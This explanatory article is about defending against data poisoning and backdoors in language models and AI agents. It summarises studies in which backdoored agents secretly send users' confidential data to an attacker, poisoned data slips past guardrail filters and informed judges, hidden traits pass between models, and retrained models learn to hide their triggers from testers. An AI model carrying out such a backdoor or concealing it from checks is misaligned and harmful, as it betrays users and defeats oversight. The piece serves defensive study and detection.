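An outlier filter converts each example into numbers that summarise its content and removes those far from the rest. Other filters search for known triggers, or for words that are unusually common compared with a clean dataset. A developer can also use a classifier or a language model to flag examples that look harmful, or check factual statements against a trusted source. The NSA and its partners recommend several of these checks, including anomaly detection and fact-checking.

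A well-written poisoned example can pass all of these checks. Suppose a training conversation shows a support agent looking up a customer's order and sending the details to an outside address, which could belong to a courier or a thief. The text is fluent, contains no false statements, and resembles hundreds of legitimate conversations.

### Guardrail models as poison detectors

*Malice in Agentland* tested filters on similar examples. The researchers planted a backdoor that made an agent send a user's confidential information to an attacker's server. They planted it in the fine-tuning data, the base model and the environment where the developer's own agent records training examples. Hidden instructions in that environment trick the agent into taking the harmful action, so the attacker doesn't have to edit the dataset directly.

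A small number of poisoned examples was enough to compromise an agent that uses software tools. Among about 4,000 fine-tuning examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, but the attack worked on 1% of tasks with 80 and on 97% with 100. For a web-browsing agent trained on 45,000 examples, the attack first had some effect with 225 poisoned examples and worked 99.1% of the time with 454. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data.

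The researchers then ran the poisoned data through four guardrail models, which companies use to flag harmful content. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples caught, then the share of clean examples wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Poisoned data, web | Poisoned data, tools | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
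| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

In most of these tests, a flag is almost no help in telling whether an example is poisoned. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean tool data because customer-service tasks are full of addresses and card numbers. The guardrails also assess each step largely on its own, although whether sending data to a server is harmful or routine can depend on the rest of the conversation.

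AprielGuard's 69.3% is the only good result, probably because the poisoned web pages contained the attacker's hidden instructions, which are easier to recognise than the harmful action alone. AprielGuard would still have missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. That number falls between the 225 and 454 poisoned examples in the earlier web test, so the attack might well still have worked, but the researchers didn't retrain an agent on the filtered data to check.

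### Poison that an informed filter misses

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every explicit reference to the subject of that preference. Other models trained on the filtered answers still picked up the preference.

A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every poisoned example in an older kind of backdoor dataset, which used an odd trigger word. Neither caught more than 6% of the new poison, even when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and both flagged clean data about as often. After training on the pro-British dataset filtered by the informed judge, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% when the researchers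 had removed examples at random instead.

Four outlier detectors also failed. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped one of four attacks. Rewriting every answer weakened most of the attacks but did not reliably stop them.

This result should be read cautiously for two reasons. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern, and most of their datasets consisted entirely of poison. When they mixed poison with other data, its effect depended on its share of the total. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. An attacker with a few hundred examples in a huge dataset would probably achieve little this way, but a supplier that provides a developer's whole fine-tuning set could achieve a lot.

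### Traits that pass between models unseen

Phantom Transfer grew out of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the teacher's animal as its favourite.

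The teacher and student normally had to come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when two models start with the same parameters, training one on the other's output makes it more like the other overall, including in ways that the output doesn't show.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared origin matters a great deal but isn't necessary. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students came to favour the chosen animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by 0.8 points.

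Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the student seeing the same standing instructions in training and in use. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with matching instructions but only 13% with none, not far above its original 9%. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect while training all the parameters of a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues are probably right that the effect is fragile, but a developer can't count on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

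The harmless animals in these experiments stand in for traits that could do damage. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions code and written reasoning among the kinds of data that can carry a trait, and developers train on a lot of both. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed between models in this way.

A provenance record should identify the model that generated any synthetic data, including its version and base model, because nobody can reliably determine this by reading the data. If the generating model later turns out to have a backdoor, the record shows which datasets it generated. The record also lets a developer avoid training a model on the output of a close relative, which is the riskiest combination according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and Tang and colleagues. Choosing an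 unrelated model doesn't guarantee safety, since Phantom Transfer worked between models from different companies.

The record should also include the instructions given to the generating model. In the original experiment, the love of cats came from an instruction, so the same model would have produced clean data without it.

### Searching the finished model for a backdoor

A developer can also examine the model after training. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the TrojAI programme to develop ways of doing this. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes rounds in which research teams had to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

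Two methods worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave as a trigger would. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful method. Purdue University's version had an AUC of at least 0.90 in all twelve rounds for which the report lists its results, and a perfect 1.00 in a 2024 round on large language models.

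That perfect score came from fairly easy cases. Each backdoor in the round had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors with perfect scores got widely varying results when tested on a dozen other models whose backdoors worked less often, and the worst did about as well as guessing. But unreliable backdoors aren't always much harder to find. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

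Detectors can also mistake accidental shortcuts in clean models, such as associating cows with grass, for planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase.

*Malice in Agentland* tested a detector that checked for unusual activity inside the model, but it raised too many false alarms to be useful. It flagged every triggered task, along with 97% of normal tool tasks and all normal web tasks.

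### Sudden changes as a warning sign

A backdoored model that scores normally defeats the rule of thumb from the NSA and its partners that an abrupt change suggests an attack and a slow one suggests data drift. In *Malice in Agentland*, one poisoned agent completed 35.4% of its tasks and leaked data in 99.7% of tests that included the trigger. Further training that rewarded completed tasks raised its task success to 45.6% but left the leak rate at 99.7%, so anyone monitoring only its performance would have seen an improvement.

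Triggering the backdoor may not change the agent's scores either. If the trigger appears in one task out of 10,000, and the agent leaks the data but still finishes the task, its success rate stays the same. The company would be more likely to notice the leak if it logged every address to which the agent sends data.

The rule can also lead people to mistake an ordinary error for an attack. The agencies' own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the numbers overnight. The rule is reasonable for crude attacks that damage a model's accuracy, but a normal score is not evidence that a model is clean.

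### Limiting the damage with separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defence that works without identifying the poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or removing an example affects only one model. The models then vote on each answer.

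Suppose 50 models classify a photograph of a road sign, and 40 vote for "stop" and 8 for "speed limit". Each poisoned example can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 32 by two. The number of additions or removals that cannot change the answer is

(40 − 8) / 2 = 16.

If a tie would go to "speed limit", the guarantee covers 15 changes. It holds whatever the poison contains, but the number of changes it covers differs for each photograph, depending on the vote. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because it removes one and adds another. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee can also cover backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

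Splitting the data among models reduces accuracy, since each model learns from much less of it. With 39,209 photographs of German road signs and 50 models, Levine and Feizi classified 89.2% of test images correctly, and at least half of the images had a guarantee against 20 changes. With 100 models, accuracy fell to 55.9% and the typical guarantee fell to 4 changes, because the individual models were so poor that they often disagreed. The developer also has to run every model for each answer.

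A developer that trusts its pictures but not its labelling firm can do much better, because every model can learn from all the unlabelled pictures and only the labels need to be split among the models. On the same road signs, 400 models reached 95.8% accuracy, with a typical guarantee against 176 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by letting the parts overlap. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that there is a limit to how many poisoned examples any defence can withstand, roughly proportional to the total amount of data divided by the amount needed to learn the task. Tasks that a model can learn from a few examples are therefore the easiest to protect.

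For a language model, a guarantee against 250 added documents would require at least 500 models in complete agreement. A 260-billion-token corpus split evenly among them would give each model 520 million tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb is enough to train only 26 million parameters. The developer would also need a way to take a vote among free-text outputs. The NSA and its partners suggest combining several models as a defence against poisoning, but models trained on the same poisoned data can all learn the same backdoor.

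### Finding the affected models

Suppose the company that buys customer-support conversations learns in November that an intruder has been able to change its supplier's files since 20 May. The company has received releases in December, April, July and October, and has trained five models from the same original base model.

| Model | When and how the company trained it | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| A | February, on the December release | No |
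| B | Early May, on the April release | No, if 20 May is correct |
| C | August, on the July release | Yes, potentially |
| D | September, from model C, on the company's own data | Yes, through model C |
| E | October, from model A, on conversations written by model C | Possibly, through the synthetic data |

The supplier's access logs show the date of the compromise, and the company's delivery records show that the July and October releases came after it. The company can trace those releases to model C through a log of training runs that includes a hash of each dataset. To find D, it needs a record of each model's base model, and to find E, a record of which model generated each model's synthetic training data. Searching the training logs for the supplier's name would miss both D and E. The NSA and its partners therefore advise organisations to track training data across "model lineages".

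The company shouldn't sort the July conversations by the dates written in them, because the intruder could have altered older conversations. It can keep any conversation whose hash matches one in the April release.

The start date could also be wrong. Investigators often find earlier signs of an intrusion as their work continues, so the company should keep model B under review and be ready to move the date back. It should take models C, D and E out of service but keep copies of them and of the suspect data, which investigators will need to find the trigger.

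### Repairing or replacing the models

Further tuning on clean data is the cheapest repair, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Malice in Agentland* reports that after backdoored agents were trained further on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked on more than 90% of tool tasks and on all web tasks, even though the clean web data came from the same source as the original training data. These cases were severe because between a quarter and a half of the agents' earlier training data was poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' experiment with Llama, training on a large amount of clean data after the poison almost removed the backdoor. But a company that doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these results its own model resembles.

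Unlearning is meant to make a model forget particular examples or behaviour without retraining it from scratch. It is most promising when the developer knows the trigger and can train the model to ignore it. Souly and colleagues did roughly this with their German backdoor, and it worked better on one model than on the other. Reese and colleagues consider some newer removal techniques promising but say nobody can yet be certain that a backdoor is completely gone. They also describe experiments in which training against bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers.

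Retraining without the suspect data is the most reliable option, because the new model is never trained on the poison. Few studies have directly tested retraining as a repair, but experiments with clean control models provide similar evidence. In *Phantom Transfer*, models trained on clean versions of the data showed almost none of the planted preferences, and in three additional models the rate was zero.

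Those experiments also show why the company should leave out everything the intruder could have changed. If it removed only the conversations that a filter flagged or that influence estimates ranked as most suspicious, the rest could still carry the backdoor. It should retrain from the original base model on the April release and the July conversations with matching hashes. Model D then needs a new starting point, and model E needs new synthetic conversations from a clean model.

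Retraining a fine-tuned model is affordable. Repeating the pretraining of a large model could cost a great deal, and a copy saved partway through may not help, because developers usually mix their sources throughout the run and the copy may already have been trained on poisoned data. The developer may then have to settle for further tuning or unlearning and restrict what the model can do, for example by blocking an agent from sending data to unapproved addresses.

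If investigators find the trigger, the company can try it on the old and new versions of model C to confirm that the retraining worked. If they don't, ordinary tests can't show whether it worked, and the company has to rely on its record of what went into the new model.
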